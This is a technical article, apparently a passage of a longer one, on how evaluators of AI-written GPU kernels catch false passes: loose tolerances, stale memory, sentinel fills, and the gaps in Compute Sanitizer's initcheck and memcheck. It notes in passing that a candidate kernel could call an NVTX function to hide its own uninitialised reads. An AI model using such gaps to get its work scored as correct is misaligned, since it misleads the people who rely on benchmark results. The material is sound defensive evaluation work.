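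The garbage passed because the evaluator's tolerance was larger than the typical correct value. A softmax over 16,384 entries has typical values near 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator allowed an absolute error of 10⁻³, about 16 times as much. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by dividing the size of the total error by the size of the correct output. A tensor of zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are.

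Wafer's staff noticed the kernel because the speedup looked implausible. They reran it by hand through their existing defences, and it passed again. Those defences came largely from *CUDA-L2* (2025), in which Su, Li and colleagues trained a model to write matrix multiplication kernels. The code already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs. Wafer changed it to keep the outputs and require them all to be equal for the same inputs and seed. With this check, Wafer reports, the evaluator rejects the kernel even on the old version of ROCm. Version 7 does not launch the kernel.

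Wafer overstates how far the kernel's reported speed exceeds the GPU's 32-bit peak. It counts about 34 billion operations for the matrix multiplication, which in 0.020 ms would mean 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, and calls this roughly 1,000 times the peak. AMD lists the peak as 163.4 trillion operations per second, so the ratio is about 10, or 21 if each multiplication and each addition counts separately, as is usual. Wafer's conclusion still holds, since no kernel can run at 10 times the peak. The reported time is also too short to read the weight matrix from memory. The matrix takes up 1.07 GB, and reading it once at AMD's maximum of 5.3 TB per second takes about 0.2 ms, ten times the kernel's reported running time. The GPU's 256 MB cache could hold only a quarter of the matrix.

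The timing also casts doubt on Wafer's explanation. In the published code, each thread block computes its full row of the linear layer before it touches the two small arrays. Garbage in those arrays could spoil the softmax, but it could not make the linear layer finish in a tenth of the time needed to read the weights. More likely, though this is only an inference, the launch failed and the kernel never ran, no code checked for the error, and the evaluator compared whatever was in the output buffer. Either zeros or the result of an earlier softmax would have passed.

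If that is what happened, filling the output buffer with NaN would have caught the kernel on its first run, because every cell would still have held NaN. If Wafer is right and the kernel did write garbage to its output, the garbage would have overwritten the NaN, and only a check on the values could have caught it. The success of the repeat check doesn't show which happened, because the evaluator kept earlier outputs in memory and each run's output occupied a different block. Even a kernel that did nothing could therefore have returned different leftovers each time.

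Wafer's check does not control what the leftover memory contains. If all the blocks had contained zeros, the outputs would have matched and the kernel would have passed. Wafer added a step that returns PyTorch's cached memory to the driver between timing runs, to make identical stale data less likely to hide the fault. For global memory, writing a different pattern before each run would remove the reliance on luck.

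### Correct kernels whose output varies

Wafer's check treats any difference between runs as a silent failure or a race, but a correct kernel's output can also vary. The usual cause is atomic addition, in which threads add their results to a shared cell one at a time so that no update gets lost. The order of these additions isn't fixed, and it can change a floating-point sum. At 16-bit precision, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048 because each result is rounded back down, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050.

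Such kernels seem to be uncommon among benchmark solutions. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench problems, and only one used floating-point atomic addition. The others appeared deterministic, so the team requires every kernel to give identical results on repeated runs and accepts that this rule will occasionally reject a correct one.

That rule can slow larger systems more. The same researchers tested FlashMoE and FastMoE, two libraries for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. When an expert is full, both libraries drop tokens, and the order in which thread blocks arrive determines which ones. The researchers are still discussing whether to call this a bug. Making the choice deterministic slowed FlashMoE by 0.8% and FastMoE by 10.5%.

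The simplest option for an evaluator that wants to accept kernels with varying output is to add a control run with the same fill. The evaluator runs the kernel twice over pattern A and once over pattern B. If the two A runs match and the B run differs, leftover memory is the probable cause. If the A runs differ, the kernel varies for some other reason, so the comparison with B proves little and the kernel remains undecided. The control requires one more run, and it can mislead when a race shows up only rarely, because the A runs may match and the B run may differ by chance. In practice most races are not that rare. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues planted synchronisation faults in working kernels and detected 92 of 143. Of those 92, 90 showed up in plain repeated runs, and the other two appeared only when the researchers delayed some memory accesses.

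Measuring how much the kernel's output varies between runs can settle some of the undecided cases. The evaluator runs the kernel several times over pattern A, records the largest difference between any two outputs in each cell, and fails the kernel only if pattern B changes a cell by more than that. This reintroduces a tolerance, although a much tighter one than *torch.allclose* uses. Stale data whose effect is smaller than the noise goes undetected, and a handful of runs may underestimate how much a correct kernel varies. A kernel that adds random noise to its own output would also get a wider tolerance.

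Integer-valued inputs remove the noise for sums of products. Su and colleagues test matrix multiplication on matrices of random zeros and ones, so every product is 0 or 1 and the running total never decreases. The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 represents every whole number up to 2,048 exactly. If the final total is below 2,048, every intermediate total is therefore exact too, and the order of addition doesn't matter. The evaluator ignores cells with larger totals and can make them rarer by putting fewer ones in the inputs. With 16,384 products per cell and ones in 30% of the positions in each matrix, the average total is about 1,475.

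With negative numbers, a running total can pass 2,048 and lose precision before later terms bring it back down. Bounding the sum of the products' absolute values is safe because no partial sum in any order can exceed it. *CertiSum* (2026) takes a related approach to matrix multiplication with 4-bit inputs. It writes each row as whole numbers times a shared power of two, then checks at runtime for a condition under which every product and sum is exact in any order.

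Integer inputs don't suit every kernel. Softmax uses exponentials and normalisation uses square roots, and neither produces whole numbers. Matrices with many zeros can also hide the fault under test, because a finite stale value multiplied by zero becomes zero. Integer inputs also don't help with dropped tokens in a mixture-of-experts model, where the order of arrival decides which data the kernel processes.

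## Initcheck: detecting reads of memory never written

Initcheck reports reads of GPU memory that no code has written since the program allocated it. It is one of four tools in Compute Sanitizer, a suite that NVIDIA ships with CUDA, its platform for GPU programming. A differential run exposes a stale read only if the old value changes the output, but Initcheck reports the read even when rounding, a maximum or a multiplication by zero removes the value's effect.

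### Checks inserted into compiled code

An evaluator runs the tool by launching the program with `compute-sanitizer --tool initcheck`. According to NVIDIA's manual, *Compute Sanitizer*, the program needs no special compiler flags, but compiling it with `-lineinfo` adds the source line at fault to the reports.

Initcheck has to be named in the command because Compute Sanitizer runs memcheck by default, which looks for accesses outside an allocation and ignores initialisation. Initcheck does not check bounds, and NVIDIA recommends running memcheck first. Initcheck is easy to leave out. For example, *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing system that gives Compute Sanitizer's output to a language model for diagnosis. The model's instructions list out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses, races, hardware exceptions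 and leaked memory, but not uninitialised reads.

The suite works by changing the kernel's compiled code. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer API Reference Manual* describes the mechanism, which developers can also use to write their own tools. The developer writes a small GPU function, called a patch, and chooses a kind of instruction, such as memory accesses. The suite inserts the patch into the program's kernels so that it runs just before each instruction of that kind. For a memory access, the patch receives the address, the number of bytes, the instruction's position in the code and a flag that distinguishes reads from writes.

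The suite offers callbacks for events that happen outside any kernel, such as allocating memory or copying it to the CPU. These callbacks are functions that run on the CPU whenever the program makes the corresponding CUDA call. Memcheck can also use faster checks that the compiler inserts, but initcheck still relies on patching the compiled code.

### A record of which bytes hold data

In outline, initcheck has to do the following:

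1. When the program allocates memory, initcheck marks all of it as unwritten.
2. When a kernel writes to the memory, or the program fills it with *cudaMemset* or copies data into it with *cudaMemcpy*, initcheck marks those bytes as written.
3. When a kernel reads bytes that are still marked as unwritten, initcheck reports the kernel, the instruction, the thread and the address.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Efficient CUDA Debugging* has an example of a bug that doesn't show in the output. The program allocates a vector of 64 floating-point numbers, calls *cudaMemset* to zero it, and launches 64 threads that each add their own index to one element. *cudaMemset* expects a size in bytes, but the programmer passed 64, the number of elements. Each element takes 4 bytes, so the call clears only the first 16 elements and leaves the other 48 unwritten.

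The program still prints the right answer, from 0 up to 63, presumably because the fresh memory happened to contain zeros. Initcheck produces 48 reports, one for each thread that read an unwritten element. Multiplying the size by 4 fixes the bug.

Step 3 needs a read, and a kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten may never read those cells. The evaluator does read them, however, and by default initcheck also checks the source of each *cudaMemcpy*. In a post in the NVIDIA forum thread *Compute sanitizer hangs indefinitely while cuda-memcheck works as is*, a user's program was copying 80 bytes when initcheck reported an uninitialised byte at offset 64. If an evaluator compares the outputs on the GPU instead, the comparison kernel reads the unwritten cells. The report then names PyTorch's comparison kernel, so an evaluator that ignores reports about kernels other than the candidate's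 would discard the evidence.

### Why poisoning and initcheck need separate runs

Poisoning memory disables initcheck for that memory, because initcheck marks every byte of a sentinel fill as written. This happens whether the evaluator fills the buffer with *cudaMemset*, a PyTorch operation or its own kernel. The candidate can then read the buffer without causing a report.

r.schulze, in *Uninitialized global memory read with vector types*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, unintentionally shows how completely this works. Initcheck reported that a kernel for adding up numbers was reading an element that no code had written, although the results were correct. The reports stopped once the CPU code initialised the buffer before the launch. The kernel was the same as before, and the thread never established why it read that element. One possibility is that the compiler combined several small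 reads into a wider one that took in a neighbouring element.

An evaluator that wants both checks needs two runs, one with only fills and one with only initcheck. If it uses PyTorch's deterministic mode, it should set `fill_uninitialized_memory` to False for the initcheck run, so that PyTorch doesn't fill the memory itself. Filling only part of the memory disables initcheck only for that part. If the evaluator puts a sentinel in the output buffer but not in free memory, initcheck can still report when a kernel reads scratch space before writing to it.

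Of the two runs, only initcheck reports a kernel that reads an uninitialised cell and then discards the value, so an initcheck report doesn't prove that the kernel's answer is wrong.

### Recycled memory looks initialised

PyTorch's caching allocator causes the same problem as a fill. Initcheck tracks the large blocks of memory that the allocator gets from the driver, but not the individual tensors that PyTorch places in them. Once data for any tensor has been written to part of a block, that part counts as written until PyTorch returns the block to the driver. Initcheck would report nothing for the do-nothing matrix multiplication from KernelBench's tests, because its "uninitialised" output lies in memory that the reference has just written to.

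Setting PyTorch's environment variable `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING` to 1 turns the recycling off, so each request for a tensor goes straight to *cudaMalloc*. According to PyTorch's *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging*, a developer added the setting after cuda-memcheck, the predecessor of Compute Sanitizer, failed to find the bad accesses behind a memory corruption bug. To test it, the developer removed the code that kept a generated kernel within bounds, and cuda-memcheck flagged the error. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Debugging Guide* (2025) still recommends the setting for tracking down illegal memory accesses, which it says the caching allocator often makes intermittent.

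That test covered out-of-bounds accesses, so it does not show that the switch helps initcheck. The switch helps only if initcheck also discards its record of old writes when the program frees memory and then receives the same address again. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* gives indirect evidence that it does. Three of its tests read uninitialised memory from *cudaMalloc*. In at least two of them, the kernel could read back a known old value when the test ran without any tool, so some earlier code must have written that value. Initcheck still reported the read in all three tests.

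With the switch on, initcheck should therefore catch KernelBench's do-nothing candidate. The memory that held the reference's output goes back to the driver, so the candidate's output tensor is a new allocation with no recorded writes. Initcheck should report an error when the evaluator first reads that tensor to copy or compare the result. It should also report an error when a kernel skips half its output.

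The switch still leaves several cases uncovered:

- A candidate may allocate its scratch buffer once and keep it. The first call writes to the buffer, so later calls can read old contents without a report. For the same reason, an output buffer that the evaluator owns is only good for one check. Initcheck needs to observe the first call in a fresh process, before any warm-up runs.
- A candidate may request one large tensor and use parts of it for successive stages. If a later stage reads an earlier stage's leftovers by mistake, initcheck counts them as ordinary data.
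- A tensor can be a view, meaning a window onto part of a larger tensor. Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, present a system that uses a language model and a formal verifier to prove kernels memory-safe. One AI-written kernel that they examined loads eight 16-bit numbers at a time. Given a view with a single element, it reads seven numbers too many. If the larger tensor already contains data, those seven count as written, and memcheck finds nothing wrong either, because the read stays inside the allocation.

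Turning caching off can also break the evaluator. CUDA graphs stop working, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.cuda.memory_allocated() returns 0 if PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING = 1*, and PyTorch's memory statistics also stop working, as the title indicates. An evaluator that times kernels by replaying a graph would have to call the kernels directly in its initcheck run.

An allocator can keep caching memory and still report its allocations to initcheck. NVIDIA's *NVTX API for Compute Sanitizer Reference Manual* describes calls that let an allocator register a large block as a memory pool, and then each piece it hands out. Initcheck treats a newly registered piece as uninitialised, even if the program has used that memory before. PyTorch lets an evaluator replace its allocator, so the replacement could register every tensor on allocation and unregister it when the program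 frees it. In NVIDIA's demonstration, which uses memcheck, a program wrote one number past the end of a 63-number buffer inside a pool, and memcheck reported the error only after the program had registered the buffer.

The same interface includes a call that marks memory as initialised, meant for padding bytes that a program never writes. A candidate running in the evaluator's process could presumably make that call and suppress reports about its own buffers.

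### Finding output that no code wrote

Initcheck's `--track-unused-memory` option reports allocated memory that the program never wrote, whether or not anything reads it. NVIDIA's tutorial demonstrates this with a kernel that should fill an array of ten numbers. The program launches only two blocks of four threads, so the last two elements are never written. The report lists 8 unwritten bytes starting at byte 32 of the 40-byte allocation, which is 20% of the total.

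For an evaluator, this is close to a direct test for an unfilled output. It needs no sentinel value or tolerance, and it works even if the right answer is zero. As with the rest of initcheck, the output has to be a fresh allocation, because pre-filled or recycled memory looks used.

The option also reports memory that a correct program intentionally leaves unwritten. A scratch buffer might be sized for the largest input the kernel supports, and padding often makes allocations larger than the program requested. PyTorch's caching allocator causes more of these reports because it obtains memory in large pieces and may use only part of each. If the allocator registers its pools, initcheck doesn't report the unregistered parts. Otherwise, the evaluator can record the output tensor's address and size and look for unwritten bytes only in that range.

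A separate setting hides reports when the unwritten share of an allocation is below a given percentage. An evaluator should keep the default of 0, because a threshold of 10% would hide the report for a kernel that skips 5% of its output. The option covers memory from *cudaMalloc*, but the tutorial warns that it does not work for unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share.

### Shared memory, registers and other gaps

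Fills cannot reliably reach shared memory, and initcheck could not check it either until version 2025.4. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, that version added the `--initcheck-address-space` option. By default, initcheck still checks only global memory. The value `shared` makes it check shared memory instead, and `all` makes it check both. An evaluator should use `all`, because `shared` skips the checks on scratch buffers and on the copy of the output.

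Initcheck targets the kind of fault that Wafer blamed for its 104× kernel, but Wafer could not have used it because the kernel ran on an AMD GPU.

Initcheck offers no setting for registers or local memory, the private storage that holds a thread's arrays and any variables that don't fit in registers. If a kernel sets a local variable in one branch and uses it in another, the value is undefined, but initcheck does not check it. A tool can check local memory, though. Huawei's *Uninitialization Check*, which documents a similar tool for the company's AI processors, lists stack space among the areas covered.

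Masked loads in Triton can also leave undefined values in registers. A Triton kernel usually loads a whole block of elements, with a mask that switches off positions beyond the end of the tensor. The `other` argument sets a default value for those positions. Without it, their values are undefined. The GPU makes no memory access for them, so initcheck has no read to report, and filling free memory doesn't change the values either. If the compiler happens to put zeros there, a sum comes out right, and the bug may appear only with another compiler version or GPU. Checking the source is more reliable. Each masked load should either have a default or feed into code that masks the result again before using it.

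Initcheck does not support dynamic parallelism, CUDA's term for kernels launching other kernels directly from the GPU. It also does not fully support some of the instructions that drive the tensor cores (matrix-multiplication hardware) on recent GPUs, or memory that one process shares with another. NVIDIA warns of false positives in these last two cases. They probably occur because initcheck misses the write and then reports a legitimate read of the data.

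Because initcheck observes a program as it runs, it covers only the inputs and branches that the run exercises. Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much this can matter for memory safety in general. They had an AI agent optimise 11 KernelBench tasks seven times each without verification, and their verifier could prove only 12 of the 77 resulting kernels safe. None of the faults it reported in the others, which included integer overflow and out-of-bounds writes, occurs at the benchmark's tensor sizes. Likewise, a clean initcheck run at those sizes is weak evidence that a branch for odd-sized tensors reads only initialised memory.

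### Four tests out of 149

GMSBench, published in September 2026, tests initcheck. It consists of 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate memory fault. The faults fall into three classes: accesses outside an object's bounds, accesses at the wrong point in an object's lifetime (which include uninitialised reads) and data races. Within each class the tests vary the type of memory, the way the program allocates it and the position of neighbouring objects.

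Before testing whether a tool detects a fault, the designers checked whether the fault really happens. They ran each program without any tool and looked for a visible effect, which was an overwritten sentinel value for a stray write and a known stale value picked up by the kernel for an uninitialised read. The expected effect appeared in 134 of the 149 programs. The other 15 remain in the benchmark as tests of detection only, with the tool's own report as the sole evidence. Some tests need two adjacent buffers, so a helper function allocates memory repeatedly until the addresses fit. If it never succeeds, the benchmark records a failed setup rather than a miss.

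Only four of the tests contain uninitialised reads. Three read memory from *cudaMalloc* and one reads memory the kernel itself allocates. Initcheck caught all four on each of the three GPUs tested, an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200. Memcheck and racecheck missed most of the faults in their own categories.

Catching four out of four bugs is weak evidence that initcheck has a high detection rate. A tool that misses half of all uninitialised reads would still catch four in a row about 6% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real bugs, but they are minimal programs with one fault each, in which initcheck can track every allocation directly. They don't use PyTorch's caching allocator, which is probably the main reason for missed reads in a kernel evaluator.

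The twelve detections are the same four faults found on each of three GPUs, so the repetition shows only that the result does not depend on one machine. The GPUs are all Ampere or Hopper models, so the tests do not cover the newer Blackwell tensor-core instructions that initcheck only partly supports. The benchmark also leaves out uninitialised reads in shared memory, because there was no reliable ground truth for them, and therefore gives no detection rate for the shared-memory mode that NVIDIA added in 2025.4. Every program in the benchmark contains a fault, so the results cannot show how often initcheck reports an error in a correct program.

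### False reports about correct kernels

NVIDIA's release notes show that false reports do occur. Each of these 2026 versions fixed at least one cause:

| Version | What NVIDIA fixed in initcheck |
|---|---|
| 2026.1 | A false positive with *cp.async.bulk*, an instruction that copies large blocks in the background, and other potential false positives |
| 2026.2.1 | Potential false positives in shared memory |
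| 2026.3 | A potential false positive with *atom.exch*, which swaps a value in memory in one indivisible step |

Version 2026.3 also added support for a CUDA function that performs several copies in one call. Earlier versions may have treated data copied this way as unwritten. Padded structures remain a known problem. If a kernel fills in every field of a structure, the padding bytes between the fields stay unwritten, and copying the structure to the CPU can trigger a report.

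Many of these problems involve new or specialised instructions, which the fastest kernels are most likely to use. An evaluator that rejects a kernel after every report may therefore reject good work and push the optimiser towards slower code. Chatterjee and colleagues saw a similar effect with their verifier. On two matrix multiplication tasks, their agent wrongly assumed that the verifier could not handle calls to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for such operations, and stopped using it. Its speedups were 2.2 to 2.6, compared with 19 to 21 for agents without a verifier. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the verifier did check such calls raised the speedup to 21.5.

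An evaluator can reduce the risk of false reports by using a recent version of the suite and recording which one it used. It can also run the reference under initcheck, since a report about a trusted PyTorch operation probably comes from the tool or the test setup. Compute Sanitizer accepts a file of known false reports to ignore. For the remaining reports, a differential run can show whether the flagged memory affects the output. Differing outputs confirm the fault, but the kernel may still have read unwritten memory even if the outputs match.

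### Reports that the evaluator never notices

An evaluator can record a pass even when initcheck finds a fault. In the *cudaMemset* example, the program finished normally after initcheck's 48 reports. In this situation, Compute Sanitizer's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, is 0 by default. Because 0 conventionally means success, an evaluator that checks only the exit code would accept the program. Setting `--error-exitcode` to a nonzero number fixes this. A number that the program does not otherwise use is best, because the evaluator can then tell a sanitizer report from an ordinary crash.

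A clean exit code can also mean that initcheck did not check the kernel. The tool needs GPU memory for its own records, and large kernels may leave too little. When this happens, Compute Sanitizer prints an internal error message that it "didn't track the launch" and that errors might go undetected. The evaluator should search the log for this message and treat the result as missing, whatever the exit code. NVIDIA attributes such failures mainly to programs that launch many kernels at once, and suggests forcing the program to wait after a set number of launches. Running every kernel one after another also saves memory, but it makes the error reports fewer and less precise. A smaller test input should help too, but it covers less of the kernel's behaviour.

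By default, the suite prints its reports to the same output stream as the program, where they mix with anything the candidate prints, so a separate log file is safer. It also stops printing after 100 errors by default. If the reference or the evaluator's setup code causes 100 harmless reports first, the candidate's faults never appear in the log. Setting `--print-limit` to 0 removes the limit.

Programs run much more slowly under the tool, so an evaluator may want to use the suite's name filters to check only the candidate's kernels. This is risky with initcheck, which tracks writes by patching kernels. If it does not patch the kernels that prepare the inputs, it may treat those inputs as unwritten and report the candidate for reading them. Filtering out the comparison kernel may instead hide an error, since that kernel may be the only one that reads a cell the candidate failed to write.

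## Memcheck: detecting accesses outside an allocation

Memcheck reports any read or write at an address outside every live allocation (memory the program has reserved and not yet freed). It is meant for kernels that produce correct output but also read or overwrite other data, an error that comparing outputs can't reveal. It also reports misaligned accesses, such as a 16-byte load from an address not a multiple of 16, and CUDA calls that return an error. A launch that fails because the kernel requests too much shared memory should therefore appear in the log.

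### One test for every address

NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* describes memcheck, in simplified form, as an assertion that the tool inserts before each memory access:

assert(isAllocated(address))

The test depends only on the address. It ignores which buffer the programmer meant to use.

NVIDIA demonstrates the consequences with a program that multiplies 512 numbers by 3. The program launches 1,024 threads, but only those with an index below 512 should do any work. The programmer wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so thread 512 also processes the element after the last one. Without a sanitizer, the program finishes normally and prints the right values.

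With memcheck, the result depends on what comes after the array in memory:

1. The array takes up 2,048 bytes and stands alone. Thread 512 reads the 4 bytes after it, which belong to no allocation. Memcheck reports an invalid read and names the kernel, the thread, the address and the nearest allocation.
2. The programmer adds a second buffer of the same size, which the program never uses. On NVIDIA's test machine, CUDA places it directly after the array. Thread 512 now reads and overwrites the first element of the second buffer. That address is in a live allocation, so memcheck reports no errors.

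The bug is more harmful in the second case, because the stray write now changes another buffer.

The run usually ends when memcheck reports an access error. In the first case, memcheck stopped the kernel, the array kept its old values and the next CUDA call failed. By default, an access error destroys the CUDA context, the GPU state that all of a process's CUDA calls depend on, so an evaluator should run each candidate in its own process. According to NVIDIA's manual, setting `--destroy-on-device-error` to `kernel` stops only the faulty kernel and lets later ones run. The evaluator can then collect several reports from one run, but it should ignore any results computed from the faulty kernel's unfinished output.

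### Why PyTorch hides overruns

PyTorch's caching allocator gets memory from the driver in large blocks, and memcheck treats each block as a single allocation. An overrun in a PyTorch program therefore usually lands in memory that memcheck considers valid, as in NVIDIA's second case. A kernel can run past the end of one tensor into the next, or into an unused part of the block, without memcheck reporting an error.

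This is why PyTorch has the `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING` switch, which gives every tensor its own allocation. Pull request 45294, which added the switch, explains that cuda-memcheck missed many out-of-bounds accesses because they "land in a valid slab". The equivalent tool for Huawei's AI processors has the same problem, and Huawei Ascend's guide to it, *Checking the Triton Operator*, also tells users to disable PyTorch's memory pool first.

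Turning caching off helps only if unallocated bytes follow the tensor. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for hardware memory checks, reports that CUDA starts each allocation at a multiple of at least 256 bytes. A tensor of 250 bytes therefore has at least 6 unallocated bytes after it, where memcheck can catch an access. A tensor of 2,048 bytes, like NVIDIA's array, may have none, and benchmark tensors often have such round sizes.

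Memcheck catches long overruns more easily than short ones, because a kernel that writes a single element too many may touch only the neighbouring tensor. The flash-linear-attention kernel that writes 4,096 results into an output with room for 64 would overrun it by 16,128 bytes if each result took 4 bytes. Memcheck reports the overrun if any of those bytes falls in a gap between allocations.

If a custom allocator registers each tensor with Compute Sanitizer, Memcheck reports accesses to unregistered parts of a block. It would presumably still miss an overrun from one registered tensor into another with no gap between them, so the allocator would have to leave some unregistered space after each tensor.

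### Padding between allocations

With `--padding 32`, Memcheck adds a 32-byte gap after every supported allocation and reports any access to it. In NVIDIA's second case, thread 512 would access the padding instead of the second buffer. The default padding is 0 because padding can greatly increase memory use.

An evaluator that fills guard zones with a pattern can detect only out-of-bounds writes, and only after the kernel has finished. Memcheck's padding also lets it detect out-of-bounds reads, and Memcheck reports the thread and instruction responsible.

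In PyTorch, padding helps little unless caching is off. With caching on, memcheck adds the padding after each large block from the driver, and the tensors inside the block still have no padding between them.

According to NVIDIA's manual, memcheck can pad memory from the *cudaMalloc* family and CPU memory that CUDA allocates with *cudaHostAlloc* or *cudaMallocHost*. It can't pad ordinary CPU memory that a program makes available to the GPU with *cudaHostRegister*, or memory from CUDA's virtual memory management functions, which let a program reserve addresses and attach physical memory to them separately. It also can't pad shared memory or global variables declared in the GPU code.

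Padding also misses accesses that jump over it. Suppose a kernel processes a matrix with rows of 4,096 32-bit numbers and calculates a row number that is one too high. On the last row, the access lands up to 16,384 bytes past the end of the matrix, far beyond 32 bytes of padding. More padding would catch this error, but every tensor would need the extra memory, and a larger index error could still jump over the padding.

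### Base and bounds for each pointer

CUDA 13.1 introduced a check of each access against the allocation the pointer belongs to. The developer compiles the kernel with `-fdevice-sanitize=memcheck` and runs it under Compute Sanitizer as usual. The compiler turns pointers into "fat pointers", which also carry the start and size of their allocation. Adding an offset to a fat pointer changes its address but not the stored start or size.

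*GPUArmor* explains how this works in cuCatch, an NVIDIA research tool based on the same idea:

1. The compiler finds the pointers from which a kernel derives all its others, typically the buffers passed to the kernel.
2. When the kernel starts, the added code looks up the start and size of each buffer.
3. Every pointer derived from a buffer inherits that buffer's start and size, however many calculations lie between them.
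4. Before each access, the added code checks that the address is within those bounds.

In NVIDIA's second case, thread 512 uses a pointer derived from the first array. Memcheck now reports the access as out of bounds, although the report also shows that the address is inside a live allocation. Unlike padding, checking bounds also detects an access that lands in a distant buffer.

Memcheck checks accesses against the bounds of the CUDA allocation, so PyTorch's caching still has to be off. With caching on, every tensor in a block would have the bounds of the whole block. Even with caching off, Memcheck doesn't detect an access that falls outside a view but inside the larger tensor.

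Memcheck only partly covers shared memory. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) gives an example in which 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 elements. The last 16 threads read out of bounds, but on the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs tested they received zeros and the program didn't crash. Compute Sanitizer can miss such reads. A sum over the array would still be correct, and filling global memory with sentinel values would not change the zeros. Compile-time checks should catch this error if the array has a fixed size, because they use the bounds of each shared variable.

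A kernel can have only one shared memory buffer whose size is set at launch, and programmers often divide it into several arrays by hand. The compiler may find where that buffer starts but not how large it is, and the tool then falls back on its ordinary allocation check. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal-processing kernel that splits one shared buffer into three arrays. If an index into the second array is too large, the kernel overwrites the third, but every access stays inside the one allocation.

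Compile-time checking has several practical limits:

- It requires recompiling the kernel, and the compiler and Compute Sanitizer have to come from the same CUDA release. Code compiled without the flag, such as a prebuilt library, gets only the ordinary check.
- It works only with memcheck, not with initcheck or racecheck.
- The added code uses more registers, and a kernel that was already close to the limit may fail to launch with the message "too many resources requested for launch". Limiting the number of registers that the compiler may use can fix this. An evaluator should not count such a failure against the candidate.
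- A pointer may briefly move outside its buffer and return before the kernel uses it. C++ forbids this, and NVIDIA has seen it cause a report that looks like a false positive, because the access itself is in bounds.
- The extra instructions change the timing of threads, so a kernel with a data race may hang or corrupt memory only when compiled with the flag.
- The mode does not support heterogeneous memory management, which lets a GPU use ordinary CPU allocations. NVIDIA expects many false positives in programs that rely on it.

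### Results on two test suites

Memcheck caught 18 of the 144 out-of-bounds and lifetime tests in GMSBench, or 12.5%. According to *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, it caught 14 of 108 out-of-bounds accesses and 4 of 36 lifetime faults, with the same results on all three GPUs. The misses fall into a few patterns:

- **Neighbouring buffers:** In memory from *cudaMalloc*, memcheck caught overruns that crossed a freed gap, but missed those that went directly into a live buffer.
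- **Jumps:** It missed accesses that skipped over unallocated memory and landed in another live buffer.
- **Fields of one object:** It missed every overrun from one field of a structure into another.
- **Shared and local memory:** It caught accesses beyond the whole region, but none between two arrays inside it.
- **Pointers that cross memory types:** It missed all 12 tests in which arithmetic on a pointer to one type of memory, such as global memory, produced an address in another, such as shared memory.
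- **Reused addresses:** It missed uses of a freed buffer whose memory the program had already given to a new one.

Memcheck did better on memory that a kernel allocates with *malloc*. It detected the out-of-bounds access in 6 of the 10 tests, including overruns into neighbouring allocations that were still in use.

Memcheck can miss the use of a freed buffer when its address is reused, because it checks only whether an address is valid at the time of the access. Suppose a program frees buffer A but keeps a pointer to it. If a kernel uses the pointer immediately, memcheck reports an error, because no live allocation covers the address. But if the program first allocates buffer B and CUDA puts it in the same place, the kernel reads B's data through A's old pointer and memcheck reports nothing. With PyTorch's caching on, memcheck misses even the immediate use, because freeing a tensor doesn't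 return its memory to the driver. Padding doesn't help in either case.

The 12.5% understates what the whole suite of tools can detect. Of the 144 tests, four are uninitialised reads and 11 are faulty attempts to free memory. Initcheck caught all four uninitialised reads, and memcheck caught 10 of the 11 faulty frees when set to report failed CUDA calls. NVIDIA's current manual lists that setting as on by default.

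An older suite gives a higher rate. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2023), in *cuCatch*, tested their tool and Compute Sanitizer on 56 small programs:

| Fault | Tests | Caught with no tool | Compute Sanitizer | cuCatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds in global memory | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Out of bounds in local memory | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Out of bounds in shared memory | 12 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
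| Between fields of one structure | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global memory used after it is freed | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Local variable used after its function ends | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Invalid or double free | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 56 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

CUDA itself rejects the four faulty frees, so Compute Sanitizer added only 16 detections. In 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues reported the same totals for both tools, and their own verifier found all 56 faults.

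These results appear to describe memcheck's ordinary mode. The GMSBench paper doesn't report using padding or compile-time checks, either of which should have caught an overrun into a neighbouring global buffer. The 2023 test predates compile-time checking, and the 2026 repetition has the same score in every category, although CUDA 13.1 was available by then. Padding would not have raised Compute Sanitizer's score on the cuCatch suite, because the tool's four misses in global memory were all jumps to a distant buffer, and padding doesn't cover shared memory. cuCatch scored eight out of eight in global memory, which suggests what compile-time checking might achieve there, but none of these papers gives a score for NVIDIA's released version.

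### From constructed tests to real kernels

A rate of 12.5% or 36% doesn't mean that memcheck finds that share of the bugs in real kernels, because the designers of a suite decide how many tests to give each type of fault based on covering different cases, not on how often each one occurs. In GMSBench, 38 of the 144 tests concern faults within local memory, but none of the 28 kernels from real applications that Ibn Ziad and colleagues analysed for *GPUArmor* used local memory. Those kernels came mostly from scientific computing, so the share of AI kernels that use it may differ.

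Both suites also omit misaligned accesses, which memcheck is designed to catch. These were the main finding in 175 of the 582 kernel implementations that Chatterjee and colleagues flagged as potentially unsafe. Many fast kernels load several numbers at once, and they fail if a caller passes a view whose starting address isn't aligned for such loads. Memcheck reports the error only when it occurs, so the evaluator's tests have to include such a view.

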